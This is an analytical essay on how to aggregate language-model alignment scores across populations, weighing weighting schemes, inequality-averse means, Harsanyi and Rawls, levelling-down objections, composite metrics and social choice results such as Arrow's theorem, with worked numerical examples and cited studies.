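Y passes the test, and would also pass the Council's actual thresholds if each population voted for the model that suits it better, because A, B and C make up three quarters of the populations and 99.5% of the people. But the test doesn't protect D, which loses 0.13, because both parts let gains elsewhere offset that loss.

The test also favours the model already in use. If the developer starts with X, neither Y nor Z can replace it, because both have lower person-weighted averages. If the developer starts with Y, X fails on the equally weighted average and Z fails on both. The double test can help a developer decide whether to replace a model, but not whether to start with X or Y.

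Giving D more weight could block the change from Z to Y, but D has only 0.5% of the people and would need more than 31% of the total weight if A, B and C shared the rest in proportion to their populations. If they shared it equally, D would need almost 49%. Such weights would also let D dominate comparisons where it has little at stake.

A veto works differently, because gains for other populations can't override it. If every population could block a change that lowers its score, D could stop the move from Z to Y. But if the developer started with X, A could stop every change that would help D, because X is A's best model. A veto protects any population that benefits from the current model, whether or not that population is badly served. With 66 countries, some country would probably object to almost any new model.

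A right to a minimum score does not depend on the current model. If every population had a right to at least 0.55, the developer would have to reject both X and Y, whatever their averages. Such a right fits Kymlicka's external protections. It also resembles the duty in *The Law of Peoples* to assist poor societies until they can sustain just or decent institutions. But a score of 0.55 would have to mean much the same in every population, and someone would have to choose that minimum.

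### Who may set the weights

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI, for example, wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. But as Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), who is affected by a decision depends partly on what is decided, which depends on who gets to decide.

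Voting on the weights is similarly circular, because the result depends on how the votes are weighted. Suppose the four populations in the example vote on whether to use person weighting, which selects X, or equal weighting, which selects Y. A prefers X, and the other three prefer Y. Person weighting wins with 90% if each person gets one vote, but equal weighting wins by three to one if each population gets one vote.

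*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a model trained on principles from a representative sample of US adults, a process that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a kind of majority rule. The 2024 paper also stresses that developers need to define the relevant public explicitly.

The organisers of four more recent exercises defined and counted the public in different ways. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked model responses, and the company compared their rankings with its rules for model behaviour. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reported on repeated surveys and discussions about AI. Participants in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* discussed AI agents with experts and one another. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Americans about their hopes and fears.

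| Organiser | Participants | Sampling | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Participants had to read English | No country weights reported |
| Collective Intelligence Project | More than 6,000 in 70 countries over seven rounds | Online recruitment | No country weights reported |
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | 503 in the US and India | Nationally representative samples | No rule for combining the countries reported |
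| Anthropic | 51,993 in the US | Separate samples for 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico | By state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity |

Anthropic's survey shows how to separate sample size from influence. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in the smallest, then weighted the answers to match the US population. Small states therefore had enough respondents for separate results without counting extra in the national figures. A global survey could do the same for countries. The Stanford forum's missing weighting rule could matter a great deal, because India has about four times as many people as the United States. India would receive about four fifths of the total weight if every person counted equally, but only half if the two countries did.

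The Collective Intelligence Project calls its participants a representative sample of the globe. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) compared the samples with the world's population and found that the match depends on the level of detail. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the samples scored above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, which means about 66% of the weight was on the wrong combinations. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because a round of about 1,000 people cannot fill every combination.

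In *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project says it also uses "bridging-based" aggregation methods, which favour views with support across groups that usually disagree. Like a double majority, this makes it harder for one large group to decide the result alone.

Researchers can also apply weights after the survey. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the OpenAI participants' judgements into criteria for scoring models. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If two criteria have the same average, one that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that only its author rated, so each of the 16 has an eighth of the lone author's influence. This is degressive proportionality applied to raters. The shorter core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt,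 and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

Equal formal weights do not guarantee equal influence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that negotiate budgets on people's behalf, with each agent sending one message per round. In 5,947 deliberations with simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and if they spoke later. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. In a separate experiment, 746 real participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but most preferred taking part themselves.

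The organisers usually keep the final decision. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes proposed through its exercise and deferred or rejected others, partly because of safety risks participants had not considered. The reasons may be good, but in Anthropic's survey only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

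In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity, independent of AI companies and governments, to decide how fast AI should advance. Such an assembly could also set weights for a global score, but choosing its members would involve weights too. If a lottery gave everyone on Earth the same chance of one of 1,000 seats, a country of five million people would get 0.6 seats on average and often none. Guaranteeing every country a seat would bring back degressive proportionality.

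## Combining the scores by average, inequality-averse rule or minimum

The combining rule determines how much high scores in some populations can offset low scores in others, ranging from completely with the average to not at all with the minimum.

### One formula from the average to the minimum

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure of income inequality in 1970 that covers the whole range with one parameter, the inequality aversion ε. For alignment scores, his approach gives a generalised mean:

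$$G_\varepsilon = \left(\sum_k w_k\, s_k^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 0, the formula gives the weighted average. At ε = 1 it is undefined, but its limit is the weighted product $\prod_k s_k^{w_k}$. At ε = 2 it averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result. Model Y's reciprocals are 1.54, 1.33, 1.25 and 2.22, which average 1.586, so its global score is 1/1.586 = 0.631. In Atkinson's interpretation, Y's uneven scores are as good as a score of 0.631 in every population.

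| ε (equal weighting) | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.575 | **0.663** | 0.603 |
| 1 (product) | 0.557 | **0.647** | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.539 | **0.631** | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.596 | **0.602** |
| Very large (minimum) | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.58** |

Z overtakes Y at an ε of about 3.6. Z's combined score barely changes between ε = 0 and ε = 4 because its four scores are nearly equal, so there is little inequality to penalise.

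One way to choose ε is to check the trade-offs it implies. A small gain for a population with weight $w_k$ and score $s$ counts in proportion to $w_k s^{-\varepsilon}$. With equal weights, a small gain at 0.40 counts $2^\varepsilon$ times as much as the same gain at 0.80: twice as much at ε = 1, four times at ε = 2 and 16 times at ε = 4. Someone who finds a ratio of 16 too high should not use ε = 4, whatever ranking it produces. These ratios assume that levels, differences and zero points mean the same in every population.

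### When only inclusion counts

Large values of ε also make the weights matter less. Suppose the lowest-scoring population has the score $s_{\min}$ and the weight $w$. For any ε above 1,

$$s_{\min} \;\le\; G_\varepsilon \;\le\; s_{\min}\, w^{-\frac{1}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

The upper limit holds because the lowest-scoring population alone contributes $w\, s_{\min}^{1-\varepsilon}$ to the sum, and the other terms can only lower the global score. As ε grows, the exponent of $w$ approaches zero, so the upper limit approaches $s_{\min}$. For a weight of 0.005, which is D's under person weighting, the global score is at most 1.80 times the minimum at ε = 10 and 1.05 times at ε = 100. For a weight of 0.25, the factors are 1.17 and 1.01.

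Small populations therefore affect the result only when ε is very large. Under person weighting, X leads until ε is about 11, Y leads from there to about 18, and Z leads above that. Combining person weights with ε = 2 does not protect D, because X still leads by 0.769 to 0.657.

Under the minimum rule, which is the limit of the inequality-averse rule, a population with even one billionth of the weight can determine the global score, but one with zero weight cannot affect it. It therefore stops mattering whether weights are set per person, per culture or by the square root of population, and the choice of which populations to include becomes decisive. Splitting population A into four identical provinces leaves the minimum unchanged, but splitting it into groups with different scores can lower the minimum, and cannot raise it if A's score is the average of theirs. Adding populations also never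 raises the minimum, so a minimum over 66 countries is not comparable with one over 20, and survey noise makes this problem worse.

If a new version of Y scored 0.58 in D, it would tie with Z under the minimum rule, although it would score higher in the other three populations. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. The new Y would win because its second-lowest score is 0.65 and Z's is 0.60.

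Exact ties are rare in measured scores, so a developer might treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. For example, suppose three models have lowest scores of 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56 and second-lowest scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. If differences of up to 0.01 count as ties, the second model beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. Rounding every lowest score to a fixed grid avoids the cycle, but the grid's boundaries are arbitrary.

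### Harsanyi's case for adding up

One of the economist John Harsanyi's two arguments for adding up individual utilities is a theorem about choices between risky prospects, in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). If each person and an impartial planner rank prospects by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is, then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

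Under expected utility, a coin flip between two outcomes has a utility midway between theirs, both for each person and for the planner. The planner's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities, so when each person's utility is at its midpoint, the planner's must be too. Only a linear function of the individual utilities meets this condition for all prospects.

Inequality-averse rules break this condition. Suppose scores are utilities, and a coin flip decides between a model that scores 0.90 and 0.30 in two equally large populations and one that scores 0.30 and 0.90. Everyone expects 0.60 from the coin flip, so everyone prefers it to a model that scores 0.55 in both populations. A planner with ε = 2 values either result of the flip at 0.45 and so picks the 0.55 model, even though everyone prefers the flip. A defender of inequality aversion has to argue that people's actual outcomes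 matter more than their expected ones.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Everyone gets a vote, but some votes may count more than others, as the blog post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* puts it. Harsanyi's second argument settles the weights with an impartial observer, described in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) as someone who chooses between societies, with an equal chance of taking each person's place in the chosen one. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility.

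Harsanyi's observer has the same chance of becoming each person. If alignment scores replace utilities, this observer would have a 90% chance of being in A and would choose X. An observer with an equal chance of being in each population would weight the populations equally and choose Y. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports weighting by person rather than averaging in general.

It also concerns utilities, and alignment scores are not utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take a population's average utility as the target for aligning language models and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support. In one of their examples, 70% of users slightly prefer an answer and 30% strongly dislike it. The answer lowers average utility, but the standard way of learning from users' choices can still favour it. An alignment score also leaves out how strongly people feel, so X's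 0.40 in D doesn't measure how much the mismatch matters to anyone there.

If a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 helps people more than a rise from 0.80 to 0.90, utility increases more slowly as the score rises. Adding up those utilities can then give the same ranking as a generalised mean of the scores with ε above 0. A follower of Harsanyi can therefore reject inequality aversion about utility and still use an inequality-averse rule for alignment scores.

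### Rawls's case for the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagines people who choose principles without knowing their own position, but he does not let them assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He concludes that they would accept the difference principle, which judges social arrangements by how they affect the least advantaged. According to Harsanyi, Rawls favoured leximin where the principle needed to be more specific.

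Harsanyi objects that this choice means acting as if one were certain to end up worst off. The same rule would forbid taking an excellent job in Chicago over a poor one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. In the invented example, an observer who maximises the expected score would need an almost 50% chance of ending up in D to prefer Z to X, but the actual chance is 0.5%.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replies that the maximin criterion for fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defends the first without relying on the second. The dispute is therefore not purely technical. According to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Rawls's set-up represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality. A developer knows the size of each population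 and could easily calculate the odds of belonging to each one, so a Rawlsian would have to argue that using those odds is unfair to D.

Harsanyi's other objection, which does not depend on uncertainty, is that the difference principle gives the worst-off person's smallest interest priority over everyone else's greatest interests. In one of his examples, a scarce antibiotic could either cure an otherwise healthy patient or prolong a dying patient's life by a few months, and the principle assigns it to the dying patient.

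Suppose one model scores 0.58 in D and 0.95 in A, B and C, and another scores 0.581 in all four. The minimum rule and leximin both rank the second model higher, although choosing it gives five million people in D a gain of 0.001 and the other 995 million a loss of 0.369. With equal weights on the four populations, a generalised mean would also rank the second model higher only if ε were above about 800. At any ordinary ε, a big enough gain for others can outweigh a small enough loss for the worst off, which is the strongest reason to use a generalised mean instead of the minimum.

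Rawls answered that maximin is a principle for large-scale matters, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that the same choice arises when a country divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients. A model with a billion users is large-scale, but Rawls meant the basic institutions of a society, and it's unclear whether a language model is one of them. Harsanyi also conceded that the two theories usually lead to similar recommendations, and that maximin can be a useful approximation because it requires less detailed comparisons between people. Applying maximin to alignment scores still requires score levels to be comparable across populations.

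Applying the difference principle to populations requires assumptions that Rawls did not make. His least advantaged are people with poor prospects in life, but a population with a low alignment score may be rich and powerful. Comparing only averages can also miss the worst-served people, such as the 90 million in A with a score of 0.35. Beitz and Pogge, not Rawls, applied the principle between countries.

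### Giving priority without valuing equality

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) describes a position between these two, which he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Unlike Rawls's principle, it lets large enough benefits to the better off outweigh small ones to the worse off. Philosophers now call it prioritarianism.

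The priority someone gets depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms, not on whether others are better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would do so even if no one were lower down. Generalised means work the same way. They rank models by a sum with a separate term for each population, so the value of raising D's score from 0.40 to 0.50 does not depend on A's score.

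Parfit leaves it to judgement how much priority the worse off should get. One of his examples can help in choosing ε. Half of the world's people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. The question is whether it would be better if everyone were at 140, which would lower the average from 150. A generalised mean ranks 140 for everyone higher if ε is above about 1.17, so a reader who would keep the unequal world should choose a lower value.

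Each unit in Parfit's numbers is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. Alignment scores are more like money, since an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. This gives two separate reasons to set ε above 0. Each missing point may do more harm when the match is poor, and harm to badly served people may matter more morally. Research could in principle estimate the first effect, but no survey can determine how much more moral weight harm to badly served people should get.

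The Priority View is also about persons. If A consists of a majority at 0.85 and a minority at 0.35, a rule with ε = 2 gives X a score of 0.744 there instead of 0.80. This lowers X's person-weighted global score from 0.769 to 0.722. Averaging within a population before applying ε assumes that inequality matters between populations but not within them, which no version of the Priority View supports.

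### The levelling-down objection

Some measures reflect only how equal the scores are. The gap between the highest and lowest scores, the Gini coefficient and the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) are all zero when every population has the same score. Suppose a developer made Y worse in A, B and C until it scored 0.45 everywhere. Y would then be perfect by all three measures, even though the change made it worse for 995 million people and helped nobody.

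Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and directs it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. Most people who hold that view also value benefits, so they can agree that the change is worse overall, but they must still say that it is better in one way. In a later article, Parfit (2012) argues that this counts against their view, because we should reject theories that make implausible claims about what can make an outcome better. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection because an outcome can be bad in some respect without being bad for anyone, as when murderers fare better than saints.

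Equality can also matter in a way that avoids the objection. Parfit distinguishes people who think inequality is bad in itself from people who object to how it came about. If a distributor gives out unequal shares without a reason, others may rightly suspect favouritism. Someone with this concern can object to a developer's neglect of D and still see no merit in making the model worse for A. On this view, a large spread is a reason to investigate how the developer built the model, but reducing the spread is not a goal in itself.

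### Accuracy and evenness in 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, by Xiaowen Jian of Tsinghua University and colleagues, measures how accurate models are on average and how evenly that accuracy is spread. Jian and colleagues tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024 on the World Values Survey. They told each model to answer as a member of one of 2,420 groups, such as young women in Ethiopia, and scored its answer probabilities as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A country's accuracy is the average over its groups, whatever their size.

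The table shows four of the models. The lowest country scores are calculated from the published gap and ratio between the best and worst countries' scores.

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest country | Relative spread | Composite (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | **0.739** | **0.66** | 0.0486 | 0.113 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.62 | **0.0286** | **0.096** |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.627 | 0.56 | 0.0363 | 0.116 |
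| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.55 | 0.0546 | 0.147 |

GLM-4-9B had the highest average and ChatGLM3-6B the most even scores, so a more accurate model is not necessarily more even. But evenness did not help ChatGLM3-6B's worst country, which scored lower than GLM-4-9B's worst. GLM-4-9B wins under both the average and the minimum rule, and moderate inequality aversion would not change that. When scores are close together, the generalised mean with equal weights is roughly

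$$G_\varepsilon \approx \bar{s}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,c^2\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average and $c$ the relative spread. At ε = 2, this takes about 0.002 off GLM-4-9B's score and 0.001 off ChatGLM3-6B's, while their averages are 0.064 apart.

Models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, and most models' accuracy rose with income per person, internet use and quality of government. Giving priority to low-scoring countries would therefore tend to favour poorer ones. GLM-4-9B predicted that around 40% of people in both Iraq and the United States trust their family completely, but the actual figures are more than 95% in Iraq and about 60% in the United States. On more than half of the questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to Americans' actual answers than to Iraqis' own.

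Jian and colleagues also tried four ways of improving the models:

- **Prompts in the local language.** Chinese, Arabic and Spanish prompts usually raised accuracy, but only four of eight models kept or improved their evenness. In the other four, the gains went mainly to some language groups. On a choice between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians prefer security. Qwen2.5-72B gave them a 0% preference for security in English and 79.2% in Arabic.
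- **Extra information.** Adding the same group's answers to three related questions worked best. It improved evenness for almost every model and accuracy for most. GLM-4-9B's spread fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255 when a keyword search picked the three questions.
- **Further training in a language.** Versions of Llama 2 with extra training in one of six languages became more accurate on average for speakers of all six. For Arabic, however, the change ranged from −1.2% in Jordan to +3.4% in Morocco.
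- **Training on preferences.** Optimising models for human or AI ratings of answers brought no systematic gain in accuracy or evenness, although human ratings generally preserved accuracy better.

Raising a model's average score therefore does not reliably make its scores more even across populations. In a second survey covering 20 countries, GLM-4-9B again had the highest average, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 had the most even scores.

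### Composite scores that reward bad models

Because a uniformly poor model can look equal, Jian and colleagues combine accuracy and evenness in a supplementary composite:

$$AE = \sqrt{(1-\bar{s})\cdot\frac{\sigma_s}{\bar{s}}}$$

Here $1-\bar{s}$ is the average error and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the country scores. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect. The formula does not solve the problem, because a model that scores the same in every country has a standard deviation of 0 and therefore a composite of 0, however large its error. In the invented example, Z's composite would be 0.099, and a model that scored 0.10 in every country would rank above it with a perfect 0.

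None of the nine models is close to this extreme, but the composite can reward levelling down even in the published results. The table shows two cases in which Jian and colleagues gave a model extra information. For Llama-2-7B, they chose the related questions by how often their concepts appear together in academic papers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they let the model expand the question before the search.

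| Model and setting | Average | Lowest country | Highest country | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.124 |
| Llama-2-7B with extra information | 0.599 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra information | 0.573 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.175 |

Llama-2-7B's composite improved even though its average, lowest and highest scores all fell. Qwen2.5-7B's average and highest scores rose and its lowest held steady, but its composite got worse. A generalised mean always rises when one score rises and the others stay the same, so it cannot rise when every country's score falls.

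Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, also multiply several quantities, but all of theirs are desirable. Their Population Fidelity Score measures how well a model imitates the groups within a population on one question:

$$PFS = \left(S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the average normalised Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and each group's answers. Adaptability compares how much the groups differ in the model's answers with how much they differ in reality, and it falls when the model exaggerates or understates the differences. Structure measures whether the pairs of groups that are far apart in reality are also far apart in the model's answers. All three run from 0 to 1, and a zero in any of them makes the whole score 0, the worst possible result. In the composite by Jian and colleagues,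 by contrast, a zero in one factor gives the model a perfect score.

This strictness lowered the scores in a test by Da Silva and colleagues of 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining answers. Median accuracy was 0.832, but median structure was only 0.060. Predicting the average of all the groups' real answers for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 cases, but that method has an adaptability of 0 and therefore a Population Fidelity Score of 0. With an arithmetic mean of the three components, the models' average score would have been 0.451 instead of 0.243, because good accuracy would have made up for poor structure. The disadvantage of the stricter rule is that it can't distinguish between models that score zero, as 30 of the 164 combinations did because they captured none of the structure.

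Using desirable quantities, such as accuracy, does not always prevent levelling down. Suppose a developer multiplies average accuracy by 1 minus the relative spread, so that the result is $\bar{s} - \sigma_s$. With equal weights, Y's result is 0.528. If Y's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.90 in C and stayed the same elsewhere, its result would fall to 0.524, because the spread would grow by more than the average.

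The Population Fidelity Score combines its three components using a generalised mean with ε = 1, which prevents good accuracy from hiding poor structure. But its accuracy component is a plain average across groups (ε = 0), so high accuracy for most groups can still hide very low accuracy for a few.

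## Testing the method against social choice criteria

Choosing one model for several populations resembles an election in which the populations are the voters and the models are the candidates. Social choice theorists study how to turn many preferences into one decision. They judge voting rules by listing the properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. The same test applies to methods of computing a global score.

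### Populations as voters

Suppose we rank the models in the invented example by their alignment scores within each population. We can say that A "prefers" X to Y, meaning only that X scores higher in A (0.80 against 0.65), since nobody in A has voted. Under majority comparison, one model beats another if more populations prefer it.

| Comparison | Prefer the first model | Prefer the second model | People on each side (millions) |
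|---|---|---|---|
| Y against X | B, C, D | A | 100 to 900 |
| Y against Z | A, B, C | D | 995 to 5 |
| Z against X | B, C, D | A | 100 to 900 |

If each population has one vote, Y beats both X and Z by three to one. If votes are weighted by population size, X beats both Y and Z, because A has more than half of the people and decides every comparison alone. So using rankings instead of scores doesn't remove the need to choose weights.

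Rankings help when scores from different populations are hard to compare. They stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so a researcher can use them without knowing whether 0.60 means the same in A and in D. But they ignore how far apart the models' scores are. Z leads X by 0.02 in B and by 0.18 in D, and each lead counts as one vote.

### When every model loses to another

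Majority comparison does not always produce a winner. Take three populations of equal size and three new models:

| Population | Model U | Model V | Model W | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | U, V, W |
| F | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | V, W, U |
| G | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | W, U, V |

Model U beats V in populations E and G, V beats W in E and F, and W beats U in F and G. Whichever model the developer picks, two of the three populations prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An average avoids them because it uses the size of each lead. Here U has the highest average, 0.67, and V and W tie at 0.60.

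Cycles also occur in real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When they searched combinations of three measures, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Using populations as voters would probably produce fewer cycles, because accuracy and speed often conflict, while a model that matches one country usually matches similar countries fairly well.

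With three models, a cycle is possible only if each of them comes last in some population. Suppose no population puts Y last. Any population that prefers X to Y must rank the models X, Y, Z. If such populations have a majority, X also has a majority over Z, so Z cannot beat X, as the cycle would require. The same argument with X and Z swapped rules out the reverse cycle. In the main example Y never comes last, so no weights could produce a cycle.

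Majority comparison of three or more models cannot produce cycles if the models line up along one dimension, such as from traditional to secular, and each population likes a model less the further it is from that population's favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. A researcher can run the same check on a table of alignment scores before relying on majority comparison.

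### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. In terms of models and populations, he wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every population prefers one model to another, the global ranking agrees.
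- No single population's preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- The order of two models depends only on how the populations rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more models, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority comparison breaks the second condition when a cycle occurs. If votes are weighted by population, majority comparison never produces a cycle in the main example, but only because A always prevails, which breaks the fourth condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow saw the conditions as "value judgments" and recognised that meeting all of them is not always desirable.

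The theorem does not apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses more than rankings. If U's score in E fell from 0.90 to 0.70, no population's ranking would change, but U's average would fall to 0.60 and all three models would tie. In Arrow's framework the result could not change, because a rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike. Arrow deliberately left out the extra information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. With scores as the input, an average meets the counterparts of all five conditions. It meets the last because the order of U and V depends only on their own scores.

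However, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns even with numerical scores if they can't be compared across people. Averaging avoids the impossibility only if those comparisons are valid. Rules that compare only the levels of scores can also avoid it, such as ranking models by their median score, provided that a given score means the same everywhere. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that letting voters grade the options, instead of only ranking them, opens possibilities that his theorem does not cover.

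Surveying only some people on only some questions doesn't get around the theorem. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proved similar impossibility results for rules that use only a random sample of people and issues, as happens when developers train models on a set of human preferences. A larger sample estimates the population's preferences better, but it can't remove a conflict between the conditions.

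### How a losing model can change the winner

Another rule for combining rankings is average rank, which orders models by their average position across populations. When there are no ties, it produces the same order as the Borda count, which awards points for position. It also gives the same order as mean win rate, a common method for AI benchmarks.

Average rank always produces a ranking, but it violates Arrow's last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. If five populations of equal weight rank three models and the developer then withdraws the one in last place, the order of the other two can reverse.

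| | With W | Without W |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking in three populations | U, V, W | U, V |
| Ranking in two populations | V, W, U | V, U |
| Average rank of U | 1.8 | **1.4** |
| Average rank of V | **1.6** | 1.6 |
| Average rank of W | 2.6 | |

V wins when W is included and U wins when W is removed, although no population changes how it ranks U against V. Every population ranks W directly below V, as it would a slightly worse copy of V. The developer of V could therefore win by entering such a copy.

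The alignment scores directly measure how far each population is from each model, regardless of which other models are included. This weakens one possible defense of the first result, that W's place in the rankings indicates strength of preference. On that defense, two populations may be much further from U because they place it below both V and W.

Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In world history, they ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

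*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measures how far irrelevant changes can move a ranking when the tasks in a benchmark are the voters. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the weaker models whose addition would change this order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, adding weaker models moved some top model by at least half the distance between first and last place.

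Adding models can't reorder the others on a benchmark that averages scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven such benchmarks by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, which has the same effect on the global ranking as giving the task less weight.

Under both methods, benchmarks had less stable overall rankings when model rankings differed more between tasks. The correlation between this disagreement and instability was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates, though the comparison includes two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which probably strengthen the correlations. Researchers compute global alignment scores for populations that disagree, so they should expect the ranking to be sensitive to the weights. But Zhang and Hardt looked for the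 most disruptive changes, so an ordinary change of weights may have a much smaller effect.

Average rank is also harder to rig than an average of scores, an advantage that Arrow's conditions do not capture. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to move it to first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the median over 4,507 models was 22 tasks under mean win rate, which orders models as average rank does, 13 under the average and 12 under majority comparison. This is probably because a model can score far above the leader on the tasks it was trained on, which raises its average a lot, but it can gain little on the leader's win rate when the leader already beats nearly every model on most tasks. If the same holds for alignment scores, a developer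 would have to fit its model to the surveys of nearly all populations to win under average rank, but to only about half of them under an average.

### Six criteria and six rules

Arrow's conditions say little about weights or borders, which matter a great deal for a global score. The following criteria cover both.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | A model that scores higher than another in every population ranks above it. |
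| Equal treatment of persons | If any two people exchanged their individual scores for all models, the ranking would stay the same. |
| Equal treatment of populations | If any two populations exchanged their scores for all models, the ranking would stay the same. |
| Independence of other models | Adding or removing a model does not change the order of the others. |
| Separability | A population where two models have the same score does not affect their order. |
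| Stability under splitting | Dividing a population into parts with identical scores does not change the ranking. |

The next table shows which rules meet the criteria, assuming a population's score is the average of its members' scores. Average rank and majority comparison give each population one vote.

| | Average, person weighting | Average, equal weighting | Minimum | Leximin | Average rank | Majority comparison |
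|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal treatment of persons | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Equal treatment of populations | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of other models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
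| Stability under splitting | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** |

The cycle above shows that majority comparison can fail to give a ranking, and the reversal shows that average rank can depend on other models. The other failures also have short counterexamples.

Suppose someone in A has an individual score of 1 for Model X, someone in D has 0, and the two exchange scores. Because A has 180 times as many people as D, X's score rises 180 times as much in D as it falls in A. The person-weighted average stays the same, but the equally weighted average and the minimum both rise. Enough such exchanges can change the ranking under either of the last two rules or under leximin. They can also change which model leads in D, and so affect average rank and majority comparison.

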